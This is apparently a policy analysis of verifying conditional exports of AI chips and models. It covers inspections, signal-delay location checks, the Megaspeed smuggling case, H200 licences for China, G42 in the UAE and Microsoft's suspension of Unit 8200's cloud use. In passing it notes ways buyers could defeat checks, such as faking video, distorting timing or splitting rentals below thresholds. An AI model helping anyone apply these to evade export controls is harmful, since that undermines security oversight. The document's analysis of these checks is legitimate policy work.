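The department said it was only clarifying requirements that had been in force since 2023. If so, unlicensed shipments to these buyers had broken the rules. But if the critics who saw a loophole were right, the buyers had broken no rules, and ordering them to switch off their chips would have added a condition after the deal, as the United States did when it demanded full-scope safeguards of India in 1978. By leaving installed chips alone, the department avoided having to settle the question or give an order that it would have struggled to enforce in a foreign data centre.

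Continued servicing may provide some useful information, because an engineer who comes to repair a server may notice that others are missing. It also leaves the United States something to withhold later. But so few chips fail that stopping repairs could take years to hurt the partner.

### How a supplier can check

Avellar and Grunewald describe checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald want exporters and independent auditors to do much of the checking. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

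A check is rated "high" if even a state-backed buyer would find it difficult to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated buyer could get round it, and "low" if a moderately well-resourced buyer could defeat it alone. The ratings are based on the raters' own judgement rather than on tests.

Before an on-site inspection, the data centre sends inspectors its export licence, a plan of its racks and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list and photograph what they find. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method high, but it is expensive and intrusive. It also depends on a good list, and US rules do not require most buyers to keep an inventory log. US prosecutors allege that smugglers have already deceived inspectors during a visit, so the high rating seems to depend on inspectors testing whether the machines work.

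Video is cheaper. Fixed cameras can watch the racks continuously, each within view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated picture. Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions medium.

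The supplier's government can also require owners to send in chips for inspection. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring back a chip that has been moved to another country. Nobody yet enforces export controls this way, but Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests highly.

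The number of requests the government needs depends on the share of chips the recipient has moved. If it has moved 5 percent, 50 requests have a 92 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it has moved only 1 percent, the chance falls to about 40 percent, and the government would need about 230 requests for a 90 percent chance.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace failed chips. That is true for an owner of 100,000 chips, who would replace about 450 a year anyway, so 50 requests would add little. But an owner of 5,000 chips would normally replace about 23 a year, so the same 50 requests would more than triple the work.

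Location checks by signal delay don't require a visit. Each advanced chip holds a unique cryptographic key that lets it prove its identity. A server in a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Servers in several places can narrow down the area.

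Avellar and Grunewald also rate this method high. They estimate that the chip's software would cost under $1 million and the network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

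The rating may be too high, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe ways to distort the timing. A chip that is still in a crate, or that its owner has disconnected from the network, cannot reply, so a missing reply is a reason to investigate but does not prove diversion.

Before a sale, the exporter asks who owns and runs the buyer, where the chips will go and what they are for, and compares the names with government lists. Avellar and Grunewald give thorough customer checks a medium rating, because they can reveal a hidden owner but not what the buyer does afterwards. They give a low rating to comparing the customer's declared use with its line of business, since a front company can have a plausible business.

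A compute audit examines how much computing power each customer of a cloud company has used. The cloud company, which rents out its chips, counts the customer's floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI work:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds

For example, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that peak for 30 days, perform about 10²⁴ operations. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The customer would need about ten times as much computing to reach that threshold. Avellar and Grunewald rate compute audits medium. A customer can divide its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would probably have to share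 information.

### Which checks survive a cutoff

The ratings in this table are Avellar and Grunewald's. The other columns follow from how each check works.

| Check | Rating | Recipient's consent | After sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Needed, unless the host government can compel entry | Possible, but the recipient has less reason to agree |
| Remote video | Medium | Needed | Lasts until the recipient turns off the cameras |
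| Random return requests | High | Needed | Unlikely without the prospect of more chips |
| Signal delay | High | Needed only to keep the chip online and its software running | Most likely to continue |
| Customer checks | Medium | Needed for private documents | End with the sales |
| Compute audits | Medium | Needed from the cloud company | Continue only if a law or contract requires them |

Requests to return chips for inspection depend most on future sales, because the owner gives up working chips for a few days mainly so that it can buy more. Visits and video checks also depend on future sales, but less so. No treaty like the NPT obliges states to open their data centres, so chip inspectors have nothing as durable as full-scope safeguards to rely on once sales stop.

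A cutoff makes one part of the inspectors' work easier, because a recipient of Nvidia chips cannot make more of them. Pakistan, by contrast, could make its own fuel bundles once Canada stopped supplying them. If all deliveries stop, the recipient's stock of chips can only shrink, and inspectors can keep using their last accurate list. But that list soon becomes useless if the recipient keeps buying through resellers.

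The supplier can also gather some evidence from outside the data centres. Ansari classes power monitoring as already usable for rough detection, and infrared images can reveal a large undeclared data centre by its heat. The images require no consent, and electricity companies already meter the power use of whole sites. But neither method can distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and nobody has published error rates for detecting training from its power use. Smaller projects could easily escape notice, since training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

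Ansari also discusses meters built into the chip that would count its operations. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. The meters cannot help with chips that a recipient already has.

So premise 4 is only partly true of chips. Without the recipient's cooperation, a supplier can probably find a large data centre and tell that it is running. It would know much less about whose chips are inside or what they are computing.

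### Penalties for diversion

US criminal law still applies after sales stop. US export rules cover foreign companies that resell controlled chips, so the United States can punish a diversion even when it has no further sales to withhold. Since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations of alleged chip smuggling, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

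In one case, the Department of Justice listed maximum sentences of 20 years per violation of the Export Control Reform Act, 10 years per count of smuggling and 20 years per count of money laundering. In another, it said a company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain from the offence.

That fine is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. A company that keeps its gains and faces no penalty beyond the maximum fine loses money on average only if its chance of conviction is above one half. Prison is a stronger threat to individuals, but the United States has to arrest them first or persuade another country to extradite them. It can impose civil penalties on foreign companies without arresting or extraditing anyone.

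Prosecution can still make the supplier's choice easier. Premise 3 requires a response to the breach, but not necessarily a halt in supply. A government can prosecute the people who diverted the chips to show other buyers that it enforces its conditions, and decide separately whether further sales are safe.

### Megaspeed, 2024 to 2026

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia hardware and provides computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Since 2023, it has reportedly acquired hardware worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, containing more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

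American officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Chinese companies may also have used chips in Southeast Asia remotely, and US rules did not fully cover remote use until November 2026. Reuters reporters reviewed company records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, including deals with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The records do not identify who used the computing power and contain no evidence that hardware reached China, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

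The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm where exported items are and who uses them. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments published these dates in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. They announced no charges and did not explain why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

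In October 2025, four months after the block, Nvidia reportedly visited Megaspeed's sites. But more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware still reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between that month and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. New York Times reporters traced the hardware through shipping records. The total is about a sixth of everything Megaspeed has reportedly acquired since 2023. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a similar figure from Bloomberg.

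Nvidia says its voluntary block remains in place but has not explained the shipments. Chris McGuire, a former US export-control official, has asked whether the block covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The chips may also have come through resellers, since Nvidia's chips often pass through server makers, distributors and resellers before reaching a data centre. A supplier that sells through other companies may not be able to cut off supply just by ending its own sales.

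On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The department did not find that a diversion had occurred. It will review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

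The listing covers all items subject to US export rules. McGuire argued that it would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most are made in Taiwan and the department had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips. The omission therefore probably matters only for weaker ones.

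Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has opened an internal investigation and offered to cooperate with the American authorities. Alibaba says its subsidiary, which the department also listed, never diverted restricted chips.

### Why the listing took so long

Seventeen months passed between the end-use check and the listing, which may be partly because of the criminal case. The Commerce Department paused its investigation at the Justice Department's request, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, which relays a New York Times report. Prosecutors may not want another agency to alert a suspect while they gather evidence. But Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive, so a listing would have revealed little.

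Critics suspect that Nvidia influenced the case. In August 2025 its general counsel asked Commerce investigators for a meeting, which alarmed some of them because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the inquiry. The New York Times did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the pause. Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance, and the Commerce Department says it followed the regulations. Democratic lawmakers began investigating in November 2026.

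Other officials blamed the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState. Senator Maria Cantwell also said in a letter on 15 November that the department had delayed despite repeated national security warnings, MeriTalk reports.

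The delay may also have been part of a wider policy. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, the administration had held back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and the department had added no names to the list since October 2025. That would explain most of the delay, but not the months before October 2025, when the department was still adding names.

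These explanations could all be true, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. Publicity probably affected the timing, since the department acted about two weeks after the case became major news. None of the explanations involves the United States wanting to preserve its access to Megaspeed's data centres. More than $800 million of hardware reached the company during the delay, and the government has not identified any information it gained by waiting.

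### What the visits show about premise 5

If Nvidia really had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, its visits that October would be evidence against premise 5, because a supplier would have kept its access after a cutoff. The shipments to Malaysia make that evidence much weaker. Megaspeed was still getting Nvidia hardware around the time of the visits, and it could hope that making a good impression would persuade Nvidia to lift the block. India was in a similar position when it allowed inspections at Tarapur while bargaining for French fuel. Korea JoongAng Daily also reports that, after the block, Nvidia's chief executive visited a Malaysian data centre where Megaspeed engineers were working with Nvidia chips, so the business relationship had not ended.

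The end-use check in June 2025 is no clearer, because the two departments did not say whether it came before or after Nvidia's block. American agents also went with Singaporean law enforcement, so their access may have depended more on Singapore's authority than on Megaspeed's wish to keep buying. Such access could survive a cutoff as long as Singapore remains willing. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the listing that Singapore's investigations were continuing and that it did not want companies to use the country to get around American controls. But the United States has to cooperate too. RedState reports that Singapore had asked for American help in tracing servers and that two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington.

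The visits could also have confirmed that chips were in Malaysia without revealing whether customers in China were using them remotely. Nvidia had a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong, since discovering diversion would have raised questions about its own sales. After one official check and the reported company visits, the US government could still publicly describe only a risk of diversion.

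The Entity List decision may eventually be a better test of premise 5. With a presumption of denial in force, Megaspeed has little reason to expect new chips in return for cooperating, although it may still cooperate to avoid charges or get off the list. If it then admits American inspectors, and the shipments through its subsidiaries have stopped, that will be much stronger evidence against premise 5 than anything that happened in 2025.

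## Conditional chip sales to the Emirates and China

Megaspeed is a private company, and Singapore's police helped American agents visit it. Access is harder when the buyer is a government or a company close to one, because the government that decides whether to admit inspectors may also be protecting the buyer. The United States has dealt with this problem in China by threatening to cut off companies unless they admitted its inspectors, and in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) by gradually relaxing its licensing rules.

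### Why checks in China need Beijing's consent

American export officers have no right to enter buildings in China. The Commerce Department conducts end-use checks both before it grants a licence and after the goods have shipped (Office of Inspector General, 2026). In China, both kinds of check depend on a classified agreement that the two governments reached in 2004, and on the Chinese commerce ministry's willingness to arrange each visit.

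The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the checks, told Congress in 2005 that the agreement had been "very useful". Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) were much more critical, and Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department export official, called the agreement "an invitation for diversion". The committee staff reported that the United States must request a check in China within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries its officers can usually make checks for up to five years. China can refuse a request, and even when it agrees, more than 100 days may pass before the visit. From 2016 to 2021 American officers made about 55 checks a year in China, where roughly 4,000 export licences were active.

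The 180-day limit is a particular problem for AI chips because most probably work for at least five years. If the United States has not asked for a visit within 180 days, the buyer can move its chips with little fear of an official check.

### The threat of October 2022

Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, told Congress that by late 2022 China had not allowed a check for more than two years (Axelrod 2023, *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*). American goods kept reaching China throughout that time, so continued supply was not enough to preserve the inspectors' access.

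On 7 October 2022 Axelrod introduced two deadlines. Once the United States requests a check, the foreign government has 60 days to make it possible. If it does not, the bureau may put the unchecked company on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose reliability the bureau could not confirm. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before they ship goods that require no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, the bureau may move the company to the much stricter Entity List.

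The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) changed the regulations so that a company can go on the Entity List because its government keeps blocking checks, even if the company itself would welcome them. This is hard on the company, but it gives the government a reason to cooperate, because refusing now harms its own industry.

The bureau added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory. For organisations already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended on 6 December. That day, Alan Estevez, the head of the bureau, said, "We are seeing better behavior," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

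Ten days later the bureau removed 26 Chinese parties from the list after completing checks on them (TMTPost, *US Removes 27 Chinese Parties from Export-Restricted Unverified List*). It removed another 27 in August 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List*, 2023) and four more that December (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List*, 2023). Axelrod counted more than 130 checks in China in fiscal 2023, a record.

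The same threat failed with Russia. The first companies added to the Entity List under the new policy were nine Russian ones whose government had not cooperated with checks, LexBlog reports. Sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already cut Russia off from most American technology, so its companies had little trade left to lose. Chinese companies still had a lot to lose, and their government could protect their trade by arranging a visit. The bureau also removed companies that passed, as promised.

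China's reopening after the pandemic may have helped too, but it cannot explain the whole change, because the first 26 removals came before China reopened its borders in January 2023. Cooperation may also have begun to improve before the threat. On the day the bureau announced the policy, it took nine Chinese parties off the list because it had been able to verify them, which is hard to reconcile with Axelrod's claim that China had allowed no checks for two years.

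The record total also reflects a backlog of more than two years, which Axelrod said the checks cleared. If officers made 130 checks that year and none in the previous two, they averaged about 43 a year, below the earlier average of 55. The threat seems to have restored the old level of access without improving on it. The totals don't show what the officers found or how much the Chinese side let them see.

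Even so, this is the best evidence in either the nuclear or the chip cases that a supplier can gain access by threatening to suspend supply. It worked because the demand was small and the companies could satisfy it. American lawmakers, however, had long accused Yangtze Memory of breaking export controls by supplying the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and it was on the Entity List by the end of 2022. A company that expects to be punished for something else has less reason to allow access, as in Pauly's assurance dilemma.

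### The conditions for H200 chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is less powerful than Nvidia's newest chips, but companies can use it to train and run large AI models. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on licences for such chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

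The rule measures chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip must score below 21,000 to qualify, and the H200 scores about 15,800. The exporter must then meet several conditions:

- **American supply.** Exports to China must not delay orders from customers in the United States. The total computing power of a model sent to China may be at most half of what American customers have received of the same model.
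- **Forbidden uses.** The chips must not go to military or intelligence users or serve weapons programmes, and those users must not have remote access to them.
- **The buyer's customers.** The buyer must explain how it screens the people who use its chips. The exporter must list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.
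- **Security and testing.** The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory can show that a shipment contains no chips better than the licence allows, but not where the chips go afterwards. The rule commits the bureau to routinely confirming the exporter's statements by any methods it thinks appropriate, but does not require any inspection after delivery. American officers still depend on the 2004 agreement, with its 180-day limit, for such inspections.

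As with Megaspeed, a visit would reveal little about remote use. To check the list of remote users, the bureau would need the buyer's customer records. The United States could have made access to these records and repeated inspections conditions of each licence. It had the most leverage to ask for both before the chips shipped.

### Approvals for 879,000 chips

From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, including Nvidia's H200 and a similar chip from AMD. Licensing records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the figures in November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and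 the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

All four companies are on a Defense Department list of companies with alleged links to China's military. This doesn't prove that the licences broke the ban on military users. The House committee's staff pointed out in 2024 that the export rules define a military user more narrowly than the law behind that list does, so a company can be on the list without counting as a military user under the export rules. Chris McGuire, who also criticised the Megaspeed listing, doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review before approving the sales.

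Nobody has published the number of chips that arrived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in spring 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads the bureau, told Congress there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank, opposes the sales and argues that even a limited number of these chips would help China towards its AI goals.

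If shipments remained small, premise 2, that further supply adds to the harm, has so far mattered little in practice. The approvals still matter because they show how much the United States was willing to supply with so little provision for checking afterwards. Inspecting the chips need not be a large task, since four companies account for almost a third of the approved total and probably keep their chips in a limited number of data centres. American officers would mainly need permission to visit more than once.

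### G42 and the Emirates

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In 2023 American officials worried that US technology could pass through G42 to its Chinese partners, which included Huawei. In December of that year G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, responded that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later.

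In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, on condition that the company meet strict security and reporting requirements. G42 has built a system of controls, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, meant to keep American chips secure and their use within US rules.

In April 2026 the State Department promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational and said that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that shows everyone the same current information. If the display showed where the chips were and who was using them, it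 would give the American partners far more information than occasional inspections could. But those partners would be companies that profit from the arrangement, so the US government would also need access.

Three months later the United States relaxed its licensing rules. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exporters can send advanced chips without a licence to Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies working in the country, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Exporters still need a licence to supply anyone else there. Other companies can apply for the same treatment, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

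Under the rule, approved buyers still need a licence for forbidden uses and users, and an American export control officer remains stationed in the UAE. G42 and Core42 will automatically lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

### Visibility and leverage in the Emirates

Supporters can argue that these sales have already given the United States visibility into G42 and kept a wealthy customer out of China's technology network. G42 turned away from Chinese equipment while it was hoping for American chips, and then built security controls it might not have built otherwise. If the United States had refused to sell, G42 could have bought more from Huawei, and American officers would have had less reason to be in its data centres.

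This is a good case for selling on conditions, but a weaker one for dropping the licences. The government learns from each licence application how many chips an exporter wants to send and to whom, and can refuse the sale before it happens. Without licences, it has to notice a problem some other way and then withdraw the buyer's approval. By then the buyer may have enough chips to keep working for years. G42 was still waiting for large deliveries when it agreed to the concessions that made it an attractive customer.

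In the July rule, the American government justifies easing the rules by citing Emirati efforts to protect technology, but also military cooperation, investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States and help with Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation. A country that earns better terms partly through military help may expect that help to protect it if it later breaks a condition. Pakistan had good reason to expect this in the 1980s. The UAE has a much better record with its American supplier than Pakistan had, and no public finding shows that G42 broke the conditions of its 2025 approval, but the United States may still find it difficult to punish a partner it needs for other purposes.

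The expiry date preserves some of the leverage the licences provided. Until April 2027 G42 has to consider whether the bureau will renew its approval, so it has a reason to answer questions and admit visitors. The date would be more useful if the rule tied renewal to stated tests, such as a successful inspection of a random sample of chips. G42 can also avoid reapplying by becoming an American company. That would bring it more firmly under American law, although its data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi.

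### The rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter of advanced chips now has to work through several questions:

1. **Where are the chips going?** Exporters now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain buyers linked to the United States. They also need one for the UAE unless everyone involved has prior approval. Licence requirements for China and many other countries remain.
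2. **Who uses the data centre?** In any country, the exporter needs a licence if the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other places, such as Russia. At the H200's score, that is about 760 chips.
3. **Does the data centre share its work with others?** If several sites operate as one pool, the exporter must add their remote computing together. An owner cannot escape the rule by dividing a large system among several buildings.
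4. **What does the exporter know?** It must ask how the data centre screens its customers and whether any of them have Chinese owners. If the data centre cannot or will not answer adequately, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, and it needs a licence.
5. **Is the work exempt?** Computing used only to recommend products or content to consumers does not need a licence under this part of the rule, as long as someone files a report about it.

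The fourth step applies the idea behind the 2022 policy to data centres. An exporter might previously have been safer not asking who rented the chips, but now a data centre that refuses to say who rents its chips puts its next delivery at risk. The rule also covers some indirect use, such as a non-Chinese customer renting computing power to train a model for a Chinese company.

The November rule keeps the July arrangement for the UAE and gives it a firmer legal basis. The July rule had relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the Biden administration, according to the law firm Covington. The November rule replaced that requirement with one specific to the UAE. Approved companies such as G42 can still receive chips without a licence, but an exporter needs one if it knows that their data centres provide too much computing power to Chinese customers.

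The new data-centre test applies when someone exports or transfers chips. A data-centre operator that already has all the chips it wants can therefore ignore an exporter's questions without losing a delivery. Chinese customers could also rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each one. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because training needs chips that work closely together, but it could be enough to run a model for millions of users.

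The rule has still had immediate effects. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to use Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia and suspended talks about other deals. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, warned that the restrictions would set back companies across China.

The United States approved hundreds of thousands of chips for use inside China, where its officers need Beijing's consent for every visit, and then restricted Chinese use of chips in countries where its officers can usually check more freely. This combination is odd because the United States could see how Chinese companies use its chips more easily in Malaysia than in China. One justification is that the licences for China cover older chips, while data centres outside China can offer the newest ones.

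### Leverage when China makes its own chips

China's government seems to have wanted its companies to buy fewer American chips, which weakens any threat to stop selling them. Lutnick said the government had not let them buy H200s because it was trying to keep their investment in the domestic chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026). Nvidia, however, said it already had orders and licences for several Chinese customers. Slow licensing may have contributed, since Kessler was reportedly reviewing every application himself. But by July, when he told Congress about the "very few shipments", the department had approved nearly 879,000 chips, so a lack of licences was probably not the main obstacle by then.

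Chinese companies and their government may therefore value American chips very differently. Tencent wants the best chips it can get now. Beijing may accept a few years of slower progress if this helps Chinese chip makers grow and makes future American threats less effective. Pakistan made a similar choice when it refused Canada's conditions and began making its own reactor fuel.

China still lacks the factories to make enough advanced chips, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, so it is not yet in Pakistan's position. Chinese companies have worked around this by designing their own chips and having Samsung in South Korea or TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them. The November rule requires a licence for many of these chips, and both manufacturers have reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for approval. Restricting this substitute makes American chips harder to replace, at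 least for now, but it also gives China another reason to build factories that do not depend on foreign permission.

Under the earlier formula for leverage, better domestic chips would weaken the American threat to cut off supply. If China would lose 40 by complying and reduce its chance of losing supply by 70 percentage points, it would do better to refuse once the extra value of American chips over its own fell below about 57 (40 ÷ 0.7). If the United States asked only for an inspection, and China would lose 5 by accepting it, the threat would work until that extra value fell to about 7.

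The United States may be able to get inspectors into Chinese data centres long after it has lost the power to change how China uses AI, because inspection is a smaller demand. The 2022 policy made a similarly small demand, and China met it. But that policy threatened to cut off many kinds of American goods, including some that Beijing wanted its companies to have. A threat to withhold only AI chips would probably give China less reason to comply, because Beijing itself had been limiting that trade.

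## AI models supplied to foreign customers

A company that sells AI chips has to ship them to the customer, but a company that sells the use of an AI model can keep the model on its own computers and let the customer send requests over the internet. This arrangement, called hosted access, lets the supplier record who sent each request and how much computing it took. The supplier can also close the customer's account in minutes and reopen it just as quickly.

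If the supplier releases the model weights publicly, anyone can download them, copy them and run the model on a computer with no internet connection. The supplier has no record of this use and cannot stop it. It can refuse to release its next model, but that would affect every user, and the one who broke the rules would still have the current model.

Some customers want an arrangement in between. A government with secret data may ask the supplier to install the weights in the government's own secured data centre. The model is then somewhat like a reactor on foreign soil. The contract can give auditors or engineers access to the site. After a breach, the supplier can stop sending updates, but the installed model will keep working. The supplier could build in a lock, such as software that needs a new digital key every month. A military customer has good reason to refuse such a lock, because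 the supplier could use it to disable the customer's system during a war.

| Form of supply | What the supplier can see | Effect of suspension | When the supplier has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Account records, and content if the contract allows it | Use stops at once | At any time |
| Weights in the customer's data centre | Whatever the contract lets auditors and engineers see | Updates stop, but the model keeps running unless it has a lock | Mostly before installation |
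| Released weights | Only what users choose to publish | None on copies already downloaded | Before release |

If a supplier has released a model's weights, continuing to cooperate doesn't help it monitor users, so it has to consider violations before the release. If it hosts the model instead, premises 4 and 5 look true almost by definition, because it monitors users through the service and can no longer do so once it ends the service. But a supplier that can monitor users may have promised not to, as Microsoft had when it investigated the Israeli military.

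### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after complaints from its employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) published the result of a review of its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense. It had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

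On 6 August The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian article reprinted in the Irish Examiner, the project followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the unit's commander. Sources said that a data centre in the Netherlands held as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls and that the unit's unofficial motto was "A million calls an hour".

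Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired the law firm Covington to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's Ministry of Defense. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), the investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open anything the ministry had stored. They found support for "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

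Smith did not announce a violation, but unnamed sources told The Guardian that Microsoft had privately accused the unit of one. Microsoft's final report on the case, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, calls the decision a suspension and says that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft therefore acted on a well-supported suspicion, without establishing what was in the files.

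### What Microsoft could and could not see

Microsoft could measure how much data the ministry was storing, but it could not check what the files contained because it had promised its customers privacy. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The United States had a similar problem at Tarapur, where the IAEA could not share most of what its inspectors found.

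Microsoft has good reasons to keep its privacy promise. Hospitals, banks and governments would be reluctant to use a cloud whose owner opens their files whenever a newspaper makes an accusation, and a foreign intelligence service would be even more reluctant. But a contract could make an exception by letting an independent auditor with the right security clearance examine specified files after a credible accusation and report only whether the customer had broken the terms. The supplier would need to ask for this before the customer starts using the cloud, when the supplier has the most leverage.

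Microsoft could have learned more from its employees than it did from its records. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, cites The Guardian's estimate that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, equivalent to about ten engineers working full-time for a year. Some engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, seem to have understood its military purpose. None of this came out in the first review. The institute says staff in Israel may have concealed what they knew.

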